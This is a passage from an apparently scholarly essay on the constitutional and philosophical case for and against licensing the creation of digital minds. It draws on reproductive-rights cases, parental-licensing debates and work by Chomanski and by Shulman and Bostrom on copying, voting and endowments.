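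Her other ground would help them more. Williams held that the law was too vague because it defined neither "experimentation" nor "therapeutic". The bill's sponsor had described an experiment both as a test of a known truth and as a test of something untried. Amniocentesis was a routine prenatal test by 1985 but would very likely have been illegal under the law ten years earlier, and she objected that the mere passage of time could make the same act legal. A statute that made it a crime to create "a conscious system" without a licence would be even vaguer, since researchers disagree about which systems are conscious and keep changing their theories. Legislators could avoid this problem by listing technical features, as in Saad's proposal, or by setting a threshold of computing power, though either approach would miss some minds.

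William Gerber, serving 100 years to life in a California prison, asked to mail out a sperm sample so that his 44-year-old wife could have a child, and offered to pay all the costs. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, first ruled for him, holding that the right to procreate survives imprisonment. In *Gerber v. Hickman* (2002), a larger panel of the same court reversed that result by six votes to five. The majority read *Skinner* as protecting a prisoner's ability to have children after release, not a right to have them while in prison. It added that its answer would be the same if insemination became as easy as writing a letter, because isolation from family is part of imprisonment.

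The dissenters pointed out that the warden had conceded he could not stop prisoners from mailing body fluid samples to a laboratory to prove their innocence. They seem right that Gerber's request was no harder to accommodate. But both sides assumed that people outside prison have a fundamental right to procreate, so the case is weak authority against an applicant who isn't in prison. It does suggest that people don't gain a right to use a technique merely because it becomes easy, which matters for someone who could copy a digital mind with a few keystrokes.

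### The level of generality

The modern test for rights that the Constitution does not name comes from *Washington v. Glucksberg* (1997), a U.S. Supreme Court case about assisted suicide. Such a right must be "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition" and "implicit in the concept of ordered liberty", and the claimant must give a "careful description" of it. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Court used this test to overrule *Roe*, observing that three quarters of the states made abortion a crime at every stage of pregnancy when the country adopted the Fourteenth Amendment in 1868.

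The result depends largely on how broadly the court describes the right. In *Glucksberg*, the patients and doctors claimed a liberty to choose how to die. The Court instead defined the right by what the state's law prohibited, and asked whether there was a right to commit suicide with someone else's help. American law had condemned that for centuries, so the claim failed.

If the couple who want a blended digital child described their right as "procreation", they would have a strong claim, and the licensing requirement would have to pass strict scrutiny. People have always had children, and *Glucksberg* itself lists the right "to have children" among protected liberties. It cites *Skinner* for this, although *Skinner* rested on equal protection.

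A right defined as "in vitro fertilisation" would have a much shorter history. The first American birth from the technique was in 1981, and even the country's first reported artificial insemination, which Cohen dates to 1884, came after the Fourteenth Amendment. An infertile couple could reply that in vitro fertilisation, unlike abortion or assisted suicide, has no history of prohibition either. That difference is real, but *Glucksberg*, quoting an earlier decision, treats the "mere novelty" of a claim as reason to doubt it. A court could avoid the problem by describing the right as a married couple's use of medical help to have their own child.

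If a court described the claimed right in the terms of the licensing statute, as in *Glucksberg*, it would ask whether Americans have traditionally been free to create digital minds without permission. Creating a digital person has no history, so the answer would be no, and a couple challenging the statute would get only rational basis review.

They could cite *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), in which the Court asked about the right to marry rather than a right to same-sex marriage, and said that the narrow method of *Glucksberg* did not suit marriage and intimacy. But in *Dobbs* the Court returned to that method and warned that a broad appeal to autonomy could also establish a right to use illegal drugs. The state could add that the couples in *Obergefell* wanted to join an existing institution, whereas it is disputed whether running a blended mind counts as having a child.

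A stricter approach might help the couple more. In *Michael H. v. Gerald D.* (1989), Justice Scalia proposed using the most specific tradition that either protects or denies the claimed right, and moving to a more general one if there is none. Only one other justice joined him on this point. No specific tradition exists for digital minds, so a judge who followed him would have to use a more general one, and it isn't clear which. The couple would cite the tradition of having children, and the state would cite the tradition of regulating new and dangerous products.

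The *Dobbs* majority also distinguished abortion from contraception and marriage because abortion destroys fetal life. Creating a digital mind need not destroy anything, but a state that licensed it would share the Court's concern that another being might be at stake.

### Tradition, equality and liberation

Cohen describes three approaches the Court might take to reproductive technology, all concerned only with freedom from government restrictions. A traditionalist approach would protect the oldest methods, perhaps only artificial insemination. A more relaxed version of it would also protect newer ways for a woman to become pregnant with the involvement of one man, but not methods that involve surrogates or other third parties. None of the five digital applicants would qualify under either version.

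Under an approach based on equality, protection would depend on what interest the technology serves. The narrow form of this approach protects people who are medically infertile, on the ground that bad luck has deprived them of something healthy people have. Gay couples and single people would have to persuade legislators instead, although a broader form could include them. The couple might benefit if they were infertile and the court accepted a digital child as a substitute for a biological one. The woman who wants an upload of herself could not say she lacks something other people have, since nobody else has an upload.

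A liberationist would go further and protect technology that extends reproduction beyond what sex can achieve. Cohen's examples include making eggs or sperm from skin cells, so that both partners in a same-sex couple could be genetic parents, and womb transplants for trans women or even for men who want to experience pregnancy. This approach suits digital creators best, but his examples all involve genes or a pregnancy. Protecting the creation of a digital child would require a more radical view than the liberationist one Cohen describes, and the history-and-tradition test favours the traditionalists.

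### The dispute over a right to clone

Legal scholars had a similar dispute over human cloning in the late 1990s, after the birth of Dolly the sheep. Robertson thought some infertile couples had a plausible claim to clone. The health lawyer George Annas told a Senate subcommittee in 1997 that cloning was replication, not reproduction, so the right to reproduce did not apply. Lori Andrews, another law professor, argued in 1998 that even if a right to clone existed, a ban could be upheld because of the dangers to the child. Cass Sunstein wrote two imaginary Supreme Court opinions, one striking down a ban and one upholding it, but no court has decided the question.

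The disagreement was partly about how much of a child's make-up the right lets parents control. *Constitutional Considerations* quotes a commentator who thought the right included manipulating eggs, sperm and embryos to give a child particular genes. The chapter argues that this goes well beyond the right to have offspring in *Skinner*, and quotes the New Jersey Supreme Court's view that the right is best "confined to its essentials".

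Annas's distinction would separate the couple, whose child would mix two people, from the woman and the digital person, who want copies. It fits uploading better than cloning, since only an upload shares its original's memories. Andrews's argument would be harder to use against digital minds. Experiments on animals had given good evidence that cloning was physically dangerous, but a state would have little comparable evidence about the first blended minds, which would weaken its case under strict scrutiny.

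### The Alabama embryos

In February 2024, the Supreme Court of Alabama held in *LePage v. Center for Reproductive Medicine* that an 1872 law on the wrongful death of minors applies to unborn children wherever they are. Parents whose frozen embryos had been destroyed in an accident at a fertility clinic could therefore seek punitive damages. *The Jurisprudence of Proclamation* (Duan, 2026) describes how major clinics then stopped treatment for fear of ruinous lawsuits, and how within weeks the legislature gave providers and patients immunity for the death of an embryo during in vitro fertilisation. As a result, clinics in Alabama can discard embryos even though state law regards them as children.

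Duan calls this "asymmetrical personhood" because the embryo gets one symbolic right and no others, to the detriment of people already born. Duan argues that it violates the Fourteenth Amendment by imposing a contested belief about when life begins, and that *Dobbs* left the liberty to procreate intact. The ruling interpreted a state statute and did not settle any question of federal rights.

In this case politicians, rather than the courts, protected in vitro fertilisation. Cohen notes that Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, and many in his party quickly distanced themselves from the ruling. The technique has a large constituency because very many families have had a child through it. The first people to make digital minds would have no such constituency, though a company with millions of customers might soon acquire one.

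A court could also extend an old statute to digital minds without warning. If "minor" included a digital child, a company that deleted a thousand of them might face a thousand wrongful death claims, and legislators might respond with an immunity as awkward as Alabama's. Duan would rather have courts practise "metaphysical abstention" than build law on one view of what a person is. Licensing could be compatible with abstention, because a state can try to prevent suffering without calling the sufferer a person, as it does when it forbids cruelty to animals. The objection to licensing is harder to reconcile with abstention, because a couple who claim a right to create persons are asking the court to accept that their digital child would be one.

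### The licence under each test

A licensing requirement would almost certainly survive rational basis review. Preventing suffering is a legitimate purpose, and in *Dobbs* the Supreme Court counted the mitigation of fetal pain as one, although scientists disagree about when a fetus can feel pain. A legislature would not have to prove that digital minds suffer, and it could address the problem one part at a time. Even in *Skinner* the Court accepted that states need not normally provide "abstract symmetry" in their laws. A statute that required couples to obtain a licence but exempted companies might therefore survive in the United States, although it would be vulnerable before the European Court of Human Rights.

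A temporary ban such as Metzinger's would probably survive too. Congress already restricts human reproduction in a similar way. According to Cohen, a clause in a spending law forbids the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to make babies from eggs or sperm derived from skin cells, so nobody can obtain permission. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional.

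Under strict scrutiny, uncertainty would count against the state instead of in its favor. The state would have to show that a mind like the one the couple wants to create faces a real risk of a bad life, much as Robertson's presumption requires. It would also have to explain why penalties for mistreatment are not enough. It could reply that suffering inside a computer is hard to detect and impossible to undo. That might justify requiring a test for chronic pain before the mind runs and proof that the couple can pay for its upkeep. A requirement that a panel weigh the benefits of the couple's having a child against the risks, as Birch's panels would for a laboratory's project, would probably fail because it would give officials far more discretion than the danger requires.

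Requiring a licence does not by itself violate a fundamental right. Nearly every state issues marriage licences. In *Zablocki v. Redhail* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin law that made some parents who owed child support get a judge's permission to marry, but it allowed reasonable rules that do not significantly interfere with the decision to marry. *Constitutional Considerations* notes that cities may require permits for public assemblies if the permits serve public safety and officials grant them without discrimination. The chapter expected courts to uphold rules on informing fertility patients and protecting them from infected eggs or sperm. These rules govern how people have children without deciding who may have them. A licence for creating digital minds would be safest if it likewise governed how people create them without deciding who may do so.

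The couple are the only applicants with a realistic chance of strict scrutiny, and even they would probably not get it from the present Court. The woman's upload and the digital person's copies are too far from any recognised form of having children. The researcher and the company would need another right, such as free speech, and the company would also have to show that it can hold that right. State constitutions may protect the couple more. In 2023, Ohio voters amended their constitution to add a right to make reproductive decisions, which expressly includes fertility treatment. A court there could therefore protect the couple without looking for a tradition that goes back to 1868.

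### Fair procedure without a fundamental right

An applicant with no fundamental right may still be entitled to a fair procedure. Chief Justice Stone would have decided *Skinner* on this ground. Oklahoma had given Skinner a hearing on whether a vasectomy would damage his health, but not on whether his criminal tendencies were inheritable, the only fact that could have justified the operation. Stone thought a state could not subject a whole class of people to such a drastic measure without letting each person show that they were an exception. Although refusing a licence is far milder than sterilisation, a law which presumed that anyone with a criminal record would mistreat a digital child would have the same fault.

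Stanford Law School's *Reproductive Due Process* applies procedural due process to fertility treatment after *Dobbs*. Procedural due process protects any liberty or property interest that existing law recognises, and such an interest can arise from a statute or from "mutually explicit understandings". Protection for people seeking a licence to create digital minds would therefore depend largely on how legislators worded the licensing law. If the law required the regulator to grant a licence to everyone who passed certain tests, an applicant who passed would have a claim to one, and the regulator could not refuse it without notice, reasons and a chance to respond. If the law left the decision entirely to the regulator, a first-time applicant might have no such claim. Someone who already held a licence would be better placed to challenge its withdrawal.

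Courts decide how much procedure is due using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. They consider how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, how much an extra safeguard would help, and what it would cost the government. The couple would lose a child they had planned, and mistakes would be likely as long as nobody had a reliable test for suffering in software. Letting them submit their own expert's report would cost the regulator little and might change the result. A company that was denied permission to add more instances would lose only money, though perhaps a lot.

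Under *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), this right to a hearing does not apply when a legislature makes a rule for everyone. The couple could demand a hearing if a panel refused them, but not if Congress banned digital minds altogether, so they would have less procedural protection under the stricter law.

*Reproductive Due Process* accepts that rule but argues that people who relied on the old law should still have some protection when it changes abruptly. The Alabama court gave patients no notice and no time to move their embryos elsewhere. The essay suggests exempting existing cases or applying a new rule only to the future. This is more a proposal for better lawmaking than an account of what courts now require. With digital minds, exempting existing cases could be dangerous if they included a million unhappy instances. Giving a couple who had already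 paid for their scans time to apply for a license would be much safer.

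## Unlicensed conception and the argument from equal treatment

A couple with no fundamental right to create a digital mind can still complain that the state treats them unfairly. Their neighbours decided to have a baby and asked nobody, whereas they must satisfy a panel before they may run their digital child. Set out in premises, the complaint is:

1. Nobody needs official permission to conceive a child through intercourse.
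2. Creating a digital mind is like conceiving a child in every respect that bears on whether the state should require permission.
3. The state should treat like cases alike.
4. Therefore nobody should need official permission to create a digital mind.

The argument from equal treatment requires only consistency, so a state could satisfy it either by dropping the licence for digital minds or by also requiring one to conceive a child. It does not depend on anyone having a right to procreate.

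The first premise has exceptions. Dillard describes American courts that ordered unfit parents not to have more children. In one New York case, a family court told parents who had lost custody of four children not to have another until they regained custody. An appeal court held that the family court had exceeded its powers, and other courts have disagreed about whether such orders are constitutional. But these orders apply to people whom a court has already found unfit, so they are closer to a penalty than to a licence.

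### LaFollette's licence for every parent

The philosopher Hugh LaFollette agrees that the state should be consistent, and concludes that every parent should need a licence. *Licensing Parents* (LaFollette 1980) starts from activities that states already license, such as driving and practising medicine. These activities can harm other people and require competence to do safely, and officials have a moderately reliable way to test for that competence. He thinks raising children plainly meets the first two conditions, since American parents were abusing or neglecting more than half a million children a year.

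LaFollette replies to the objection that people have a right to have children by arguing that the right is conditional. People have a right to drive if they are competent, and a right to rear children if they will not abuse or neglect them. Licensing is a way to check whether an applicant meets the condition. LaFollette acknowledges that this means predicting mistreatment before it has happened, but he thinks prior restraint is acceptable when the possible harm is serious and the restriction fairly minor. He considers this restriction fairly minor, since people refused a licence could still vote, speak and apply again. They could, but few people who badly wanted a child would call the restriction minor.

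His third condition is the hardest to meet. He wants to exclude only very bad parents, and cites a questionnaire from Nashville General Hospital that placed 20 per cent of the people interviewed in a risk group. Within a year, serious breakdowns between parent and child were four to five times as common in that group as among the rest. But most of the risk group may still have been adequate parents. If the rate among the rest was 2 per cent, for example, it was at most 10 per cent in the risk group, and refusing the whole group would have excluded at least nine adequate parents for every bad one.

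Regulators of digital minds have no such questionnaire, because nobody has a record of how creators treat those minds. LaFollette says that a state should stop licensing an activity if the tests are bad enough, which supports the objector. But he adds in a footnote that a less reliable test can be acceptable when the possible harm is very great and the burden on applicants is light. A crude test might therefore be enough to refuse a company its millionth instance but not to refuse a couple their only child.

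Adoption is LaFollette's best evidence of inconsistency. States already investigate people who want to adopt, and he reports that adopted children were five times less likely than others to suffer abuse from their parents. In *Licensing Parents Revisited* (2010), he compares parents with doctors and lawyers, whom states license because patients and clients are highly vulnerable to them. A digital mind is at least as vulnerable to whoever controls its hardware. LaFollette would accept milder measures than a ban on unlicensed parents, such as tax incentives for people who get a licence and closer scrutiny of those who don't. A state could treat the makers of digital minds the same way.

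Tittle (2012), in *The Inconsistency of Not Licensing Parents*, makes a similar argument from human cloning. Tittle doubts that any society would let someone clone a private workforce or a little army, and thinks it inconsistent to regulate such cloning but not ordinary parents.

Some philosophers reject the comparison with adoption. Barry and Leland's *Do Parental Licensing Schemes Violate the Rights of Biological Parents?* discusses S. Matthew Liao, who believes there are principled grounds for rejecting licences for biological parents but not for adoptive ones. Even if he is right, the creator of a digital mind would still have to show that making one is relevantly like being a biological parent.

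### Jackson's two couples

British law has treated people who conceive in a clinic differently from people who conceive through sex. Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, before treating a woman, a clinic had to take account of the welfare of any child who might result, including its need for a father. The law professor Emily Jackson wanted Parliament to delete this "welfare principle". In *Conception and the irrelevance of the welfare principle*, Jackson (2002) argued that whether people got treatment should not depend on the welfare of their future children, though she did not claim that anyone was entitled to treatment.

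A shorter version, *Fertility treatment* (Jackson 2003), compares two couples who have stopped using contraception. Couple A conceive within months. Couple B do not, because the woman has blocked fallopian tubes. They are willing to pay for in vitro fertilisation themselves, but the clinic must first judge whether they are fit to be parents, and will consult their family doctor. Couple A could be drug addicts who have lost six children to the local authority, and nobody would stop them from conceiving another child.

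Jackson gives two reasons for leaving couple A alone. Stopping them would violate their bodies and their sexual privacy, and deciding whether to have a child is part of directing one's own life. Only the first reason depends on intercourse. Since the second applies to both couples, she concludes that the law takes advantage of couple B's infertility. LSE's *Reform of the pre-conception welfare principle*, an account of her influence on the law, adds that the state needs a better reason to interfere than that interfering is easy.

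She also thinks that clinics lack the information to judge parents, and that the rule makes little sense. Read literally, it would let a clinic refuse treatment only if the child would be better off never existing, and she finds such a case difficult to imagine. It is much easier to imagine with digital minds, because a designer could build one that was always in pain.

British regulators accepted part of her criticism. From 2005 they asked clinics to look for a risk of serious harm rather than judge whether patients would be good parents. In 2008 Parliament told clinics to consider a child's need for "supportive parenting" instead of the need for a father. Under a 2009 code of practice, clinics presume that patients will provide it unless there is reasonable cause for concern. The welfare principle still applies, but a clinic now needs evidence to refuse treatment.

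Jackson does not object when doctors consider whether a technique is safe for the children it produces, just as they would not give a pregnant woman a drug that causes birth defects. This exception matters for digital minds because a licence to create one could involve two checks, one on whether the mind's design is likely to make it suffer and one on whether the applicants would look after it well. Her argument counts against only the second check.

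The argument from equal treatment is also stronger for some couples than for others. Couple B can complain because bad luck has deprived them of something couple A have. A fertile couple who would simply prefer a digital child have no such complaint, since they can have a human child without permission, as other fertile couples can.

### Botterell and McLeod on adoptive parents

The philosophers Carolyn McLeod and Andrew Botterell, who have adopted a child, describe Ontario's requirements for adoption in *‘Not for the faint of heart’*. The province required references, police checks, a medical examination, meetings with a social worker, and 28 to 32 hours of parenting classes. For a private or international adoption, a couple paid $1,400 for the classes and more than $2,500 for the home study. Ontario required none of this of people who conceived, with or without help.

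Natalie Gamble, a British solicitor whose clients become parents through surrogacy, makes a complaint like Jackson's. She thinks it unfair to vet her clients when fertile people are not vetted. In *Licensing Parents in International Contract Pregnancies*, Botterell and McLeod (2016) reply that this begs the question by assuming that surrogacy is relevantly like intercourse and relevantly unlike adoption. People who hire a surrogate depend on other people's help, as adopters do, and may have no biological tie to the child.

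Gamble could reply that her clients, unlike adopters, are exercising a right to reproduce. Botterell and McLeod deny that this is true of all her clients. Like Robertson, they think the right does not cover couples who use a donated egg, donated sperm and a surrogate. The child would not exist without the couple, but that does not show that they have reproduced, because the same is true of the fertility doctor, and nobody thinks the doctor has reproduced.

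Their earlier chapter, *Can a Right to Reproduce Justify the Status Quo on Parental Licensing?*, accepts a right to become a parent and a right to control one's own body, but questions whether there is a further right to reproduce. Adopters can claim the right to become a parent just as well as anyone else. This second argument is less secure than the first, as they partly concede, because it depends on showing that people's reasons for wanting a genetic child are usually poor.

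The first argument alone is a problem for the couple who want a blended digital child. Unless a brain scan can substitute for genes, Botterell and McLeod would class the couple with adoptive parents, who need a licence.

The couple might point out that adopters take over responsibility for a child who already exists, so someone has to make sure the handover goes well. McLeod and Botterell reply that acquiring responsibility for a new child deserves as much care as taking it over from someone else. This seems right, and it applies to a new mind of any kind.

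The argument from equal treatment shows only that if adopters need a licence, some other parents do too. A government could also treat both groups equally by no longer vetting adopters. Botterell and McLeod doubt that it should do this, and favour at least police checks for adopters and many other prospective parents. A government could reasonably ask for the same checks on the makers of digital minds.

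### Differences that might justify a licence

Anyone who finds LaFollette's conclusion too extreme needs a reason not to license conception through intercourse that doesn't equally protect digital creators. The most obvious is Jackson's point about bodies. Daniel Engster, a political theorist whom McLeod and Botterell discuss, observes that requiring biological parents to have a licence would burden women most. A woman who became pregnant without one might have to choose between an abortion and losing her baby, or might hide the pregnancy and go without medical care. None of the five applicants would face that choice. Enforcement could still intrude on their homes if they ran the mind there. It might intrude even more on the digital person, because an inspector looking for hidden copies might have to search the system on which that person thinks.

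Professionals are already involved in assisted reproduction, so a state can make a licence a condition of their help, as Botterell and McLeod note. Jackson rightly replies that convenience does not justify a rule, but if there is a good reason to protect new minds, the ease of applying the rule removes a common excuse for doing nothing. McLeod and Botterell add that nobody conceives by accident through a fertility clinic. But a laboratory might create a mind by accident, as Birch fears, so a licensing requirement would have to cover some people who did not know that they needed a licence.

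A state can easily check compliance in a data centre with records and staff. In a private house, checking may be harder than it is with human parents, because a running program doesn't become visible as a pregnancy eventually does. LaFollette suggests that a state might find new homes for the babies of unlicensed parents instead of punishing the parents. It could do the same for an unlicensed mind, but it could not be sure that the maker had kept no copy.

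Digital minds can also be created faster, in larger numbers and to a more exact design. Unlike the other differences, this one affects how much harm a creator could do, because the creator can set a mind's sensitivity to pain and then copy that mind at will. The table shows which differences apply to each applicant.

| Applicant | Enforcement reaches the body or home | Professionals already involved | Compliance easy to check | Faster, larger or more exactly designed |
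|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, one upload | The home, if she runs it there | Yes, for the scan | Only if a firm hosts the upload | Faster, but a single copy with no new design |
| Couple, blended child | The home, if they run it there | Yes, for the scans | Only if a firm hosts the child | Partly designed, but a single child |
| Researcher | No | Yes | Yes, in a laboratory | Exactly designed, but a single mind |
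| Company, a million instances | No | Yes, its own staff | Yes, in a data centre | All three |
| Digital person, a thousand copies | Possibly the system it runs on | Perhaps only a hosting firm | Only if a firm hosts the copies | Faster and larger, but with no new design |

The company cannot argue from equal treatment, because every difference that favours a licence applies to it. The researcher's argument is hardly stronger. The worries about numbers and design do not apply to the woman, but she is not trying to become a parent, so couple A are a poor comparison for her.

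An infertile couple have the best claim to equal treatment. They differ little from couple B, except that nobody knows how a blended mind will turn out, and a safety check of the kind Jackson accepts would address that uncertainty. They could fairly ask the regulator to presume, as British clinics now must, that they will be supportive parents.

### Chomanski's professor and farmers

Chomanski (2023), in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, compares makers of digital minds with a wider range of people whom the law leaves alone. He thinks it should be legal to build artificial persons whose strongest desire is to serve human beings, though he accepts that doing so may well be immoral. He suspects that it harms nobody, given the non-identity problem, but he thinks it should be legal even if it does.

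Chomanski considers a philosophy professor who wants a gifted student to become his intellectual heir. When she asks for career advice, he praises graduate school and deliberately leaves out his former students who are happy in business, law or journalism. She trusts him completely and forms an overwhelming desire to be a philosopher. A man named Clancy hears of this, kidnaps the professor and locks him in a utility closet. Clancy's response is plainly excessive, and Chomanski infers that it would also be excessive for a state to punish the professor.

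Force might be justified against the professor if he had slipped a mind-control pill into the student's water. Chomanski thinks building a servant is different, because the pill overrides values the student already has, whereas an artificial person has no values until someone programs them in. He prefers a version in which the student is a newcomer with no career plans. The professor gradually instils a love of philosophy in her and then steers her towards graduate school, and locking him up for this still seems wrong.

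The farm case is closer to procreation. Old McDonald and Wendy conceive a son, Ronald, only because they want help on the farm, and they raise him to be an obedient farmworker. They would let him leave, but grudgingly. Their neighbour Denny kidnaps Ronald to give him a better upbringing or, in another version, locks the parents in her barn for a year. Chomanski thinks Denny goes too far, even if the McDonalds denied their son's moral status and even if they had genetically engineered him to be obedient.

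Chomanski allows that the law might forbid building an extremely servile machine, such as Schwitzgebel and Garza's robot butler, which would gladly die to prevent a 1 per cent chance of its owner's death. But people will disagree about where to draw the line, for example over a butler that would die to prevent a 10 or a 50 per cent chance. He suggests a vague law against creating machines with "grossly inadequate" self-respect, which different communities could interpret through their own courts. A licence might work better. Under a vague criminal law, a maker might learn only at trial that a design was too servile, whereas a licensing body could say so before anyone built it.

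Chomanski briefly considers something like a licence. In this version of the case, Clancy first forbids the professor to advise students and locks him up only when he ignores the ban. Chomanski doubts that issuing a ban first makes much difference, because the ban still depends on a threat of violence that would be wrong to carry out.

But this argument would also count against driving licences. It would be outrageous for a neighbour to confiscate someone's driving licence and lock them in a shed for driving without it, yet few people object when a court jails a driver who keeps driving after a ban. Like the neighbour, Clancy has no authority, holds no hearing and follows no published rule. (Chomanski says the kidnapping would seem excessive even if Clancy were a police chief, but a police chief who invented his own offence would also lack authority.) Someone who also rejects driving licences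 can accept the argument, but then it isn't specific to digital minds.

Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Libertarianism and Parental Licensing* rejects LaFollette's view that doctors and lawyers need licences, but argues that licensing parents could reduce the state's total interference in private life. Similarly, one check before a digital mind is created might replace years of inspections.

Refusing a licence also differs from the kidnappings because it separates nobody, whereas Denny takes a boy from the only home he knows. The regulator could often enforce the refusal without locking anyone up, for example by telling hosting firms not to run the mind. Chomanski himself prefers non-violent measures in another example, about nuns who raise foundlings to disregard their own interests. He suggests withdrawing any public funding and letting the neighbours refuse to deal with the convent.

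His examples involve people who end up fairly content, but the main purpose of a mind-creation licence is to prevent misery. Suppose the McDonalds had engineered Ronald to spend an hour of each day in agony because it made him a more careful worker. If taking him away could stop the pain, it would no longer seem excessive, and most people would want the law to forbid the engineering.

Chomanski never appeals to a right to procreate, and the professor case could hardly depend on one, so applicants who are nothing like parents can also use his argument. But relying on a general presumption against coercion makes the argument a weaker objection to licensing, because any sufficiently good reason can override that presumption, and preventing severe suffering is a very good reason.

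The farm case may nevertheless depend on an unstated appeal to parental rights. Suppose a warehouse company, rather than a married couple, hires surrogates to bear children, raises them to love warehouse work, and lets them leave when they grow up. Many people who think Denny should leave the McDonalds alone would want the state to stop the company, much as Tittle expects it to stop someone who clones a private workforce. If so, Denny's behaviour seems wrong partly because Ronald is the McDonalds' own son. A company that built willing servants could then rely on the case only if it showed that it had a comparable claim to them.

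## Digital minds as parents and as the minds created

A human couple who object to needing a licence can point out that their neighbours conceived a child without one. A digital person can make the more serious complaint that a state that lets humans reproduce freely but makes digital minds apply for permission seems to treat one kind of person as inferior to another. The digital person might argue that if its mind is just like a human one, it has the same moral status and therefore the same right to reproduce without permission.

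Bostrom and Shulman accept that such a being would have the same status, but deny that equal status always calls for equal treatment. For example, if only one of two patients can have a life-saving treatment, it may be right to give it to the younger one, who will benefit more, although both matter equally. They think rights such as freedom of reproduction "require adaptation" when the holder has a superhuman ability to exercise them. They compare this with campaign finance laws, which may restrict what billionaires spend on political speech.

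In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest testing such rules by asking whether people would accept them for human beings with the same abilities. They imagine people pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor that produces a baby every few minutes. At one baby every five minutes, a single parent could have more than 100,000 children a year. They expect that society would then limit how fast people reproduced, perhaps by issuing a fixed number of permits. If so, a similar limit on digital minds need not be discriminatory.

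This answer works well for speed and numbers, but it doesn't justify closer scrutiny. A society with these reactors might still let anyone have one baby every few years without asking a panel, and a digital person who reproduced at that pace could demand the same treatment. The state would have to rely on some other difference, such as a maker's control over how much the new mind can suffer. Even that is a weak reason to stop a digital person from making an exact copy of itself, because the original's life is good evidence of how such a mind fares.

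### A billion minds in a month

Suppose a digital person copies itself once a day, and every copy does the same. The population doubles daily, so after 30 days there are 2³⁰ minds, or about 1.07 billion. A human population growing by 1 per cent a year doubles about every 70 years, so thirty doublings would take nearly 2,100 years.

These minds would need computers to run on, and nobody can build computers that fast. Shulman and Bostrom accept that such limits would eventually stop the growth. But even if the hardware available for digital minds doubled just once a year, the thirty doublings would take only thirty years.

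If a digital mind applying for a license has a right to make a thousand copies of itself, each copy would have the same right, because it would be as much a person as the original. Three rounds of copying would then produce more than a billion minds.

Even a low limit on the number of copies each mind may make can fail if every copy gets the same allowance. If each mind may make one copy in its life, and does so the day after it comes into existence, one mind becomes 31 after 30 days. If each may make two, one on each of its first two days, there are more than 3.5 million. A regulator could avoid this by giving the original a single allowance to share with all its descendants. But later copies might then have no right to reproduce, whereas human beings don't lose that right when their grandparents have had large families.

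### Votes and a guaranteed income

Bostrom and Shulman think that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Suppose a town votes by 5,100 to 4,900 to close a data centre. A digital person on the losing side could reverse the result in a second vote by making 201 copies of itself, because each copy would start as an adult with its original's opinions. If the original and every copy each made one new copy a day, they would have enough votes in eight days. A human family could try the same by having more children, but the children would take years to reach voting age and might disagree with their parents.

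A guaranteed income would be just as vulnerable to rapid copying. Suppose a country of 10 million people pays each of them $12,000 a year, for a total of $120 billion. If one digital resident and its copies doubled in number every day for 30 days and all of them qualified, the same budget would pay everyone about $111 a year. No human could live on that, though a digital mind might. Paying according to benefit would be no better for humans because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, it could mean buying a year of life for a digital mind instead of a day for a human.

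Both problems arise only if society has given digital minds votes and an income. A state that gave them neither could not cite these dangers to justify limiting their reproduction, though it could still cite the welfare of the copies.

### A cap, an endowment or a share of a vote

A cap on copying restricts reproduction. It would protect elections and budgets, but it could also encourage the deletion of existing minds. Shulman and Bostrom note that fast copying may make it profitable to delete an old mind and replace it with a newer one. If the cap applied to the number of minds running at once, deletion would also free a place under it, so the law would have to forbid killing one copy to make room for another.

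A duty to endow each copy looks milder. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that parents with baby reactors might have to post a bond large enough to meet each child's needs. If a digital mind cost $100 a year to run and safe investments earned 2 per cent above inflation, an endowment of $5,000 would support it indefinitely, and a thousand copies would need $5 million. Formally, this rule regulates only the cost that reproduction imposes on other people. But someone who can't raise $5,000 can't make a copy, and in *O'Donoghue* a fee of £295 was enough to impair the right to marry. The state could avoid this by paying for the first copy. If it collected the money before each copy ran, the endowment would itself be a simple mind-creation licence, though it would leave officials little discretion.

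An endowment for upkeep might not cover harm that the copies did to others. Solum (2026), in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, reproduces the abstract of a paper by Claudio Zucca on who pays when an AI entity causes harm. Zucca argues that requiring each entity to hold some capital achieves little if owners can create entities at almost no cost and split their activities among them. Entities that run on the same model may also share a defect and cause harm simultaneously, so pooling the risk doesn't work. The same problem could affect upkeep, since a thousand copies of an accountant might all lose their jobs at once when a better one came on the market. An insurance fund sized for a few failures a year would then run out of money.

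An endowment does not protect elections either. At $5,000 a copy, a rich digital person could create the 201 voting copies it needed for about $1 million. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the creator of a copy might have to share its own voting power with it. The original and its 201 copies would then share one vote, so copying would gain the original no extra votes.

Sharing votes leaves the digital person free to reproduce but disadvantages the copies. They may come to disagree with the original and with one another, yet after ten years of separate lives each would still have only 1/202 of a vote on laws that bound it completely. Bostrom and Shulman defend limits on the political power of copies that result from illegal mass-replication, because such limits remove the incentive to make them. This is a serious reason, but the limits penalise copies for how they came into existence, as older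 laws did when they stopped children from inheriting because their parents hadn't married. A fairer rule would give each copy a full vote after a delay long enough that nobody could plan an election around it.

An endowment and a delayed vote would deal with most of the burden that copying puts on the public. A state that could enforce both would need a further reason for a strict cap, such as a shortage of computing power or evidence that the copies were miserable.

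### Copying oneself and creating someone else

In a footnote, Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the same one. The answer depends largely on what happens to the original. If a digital person stores a backup and runs it only after an accident has destroyed the original, there is never more than one of them, and the restored mind is most naturally seen as a continuation of the same person. Bostrom and Shulman think that a move from one computer to another can give people what they care about in survival. Preventing a digital person from being restored from a backup would therefore be more like refusing them medical treatment than refusing them a child.

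A copy that runs alongside its original soon leads a separate life. Neither feels the other's pain, and after a year they might dislike each other. The copy then resembles a twin, but also a child, because the original deliberately created it. It can also be a continuation of the original. If the original dies a week after making the copy, the copy carries on the life they shared before the copying, even though they were different people during that week.

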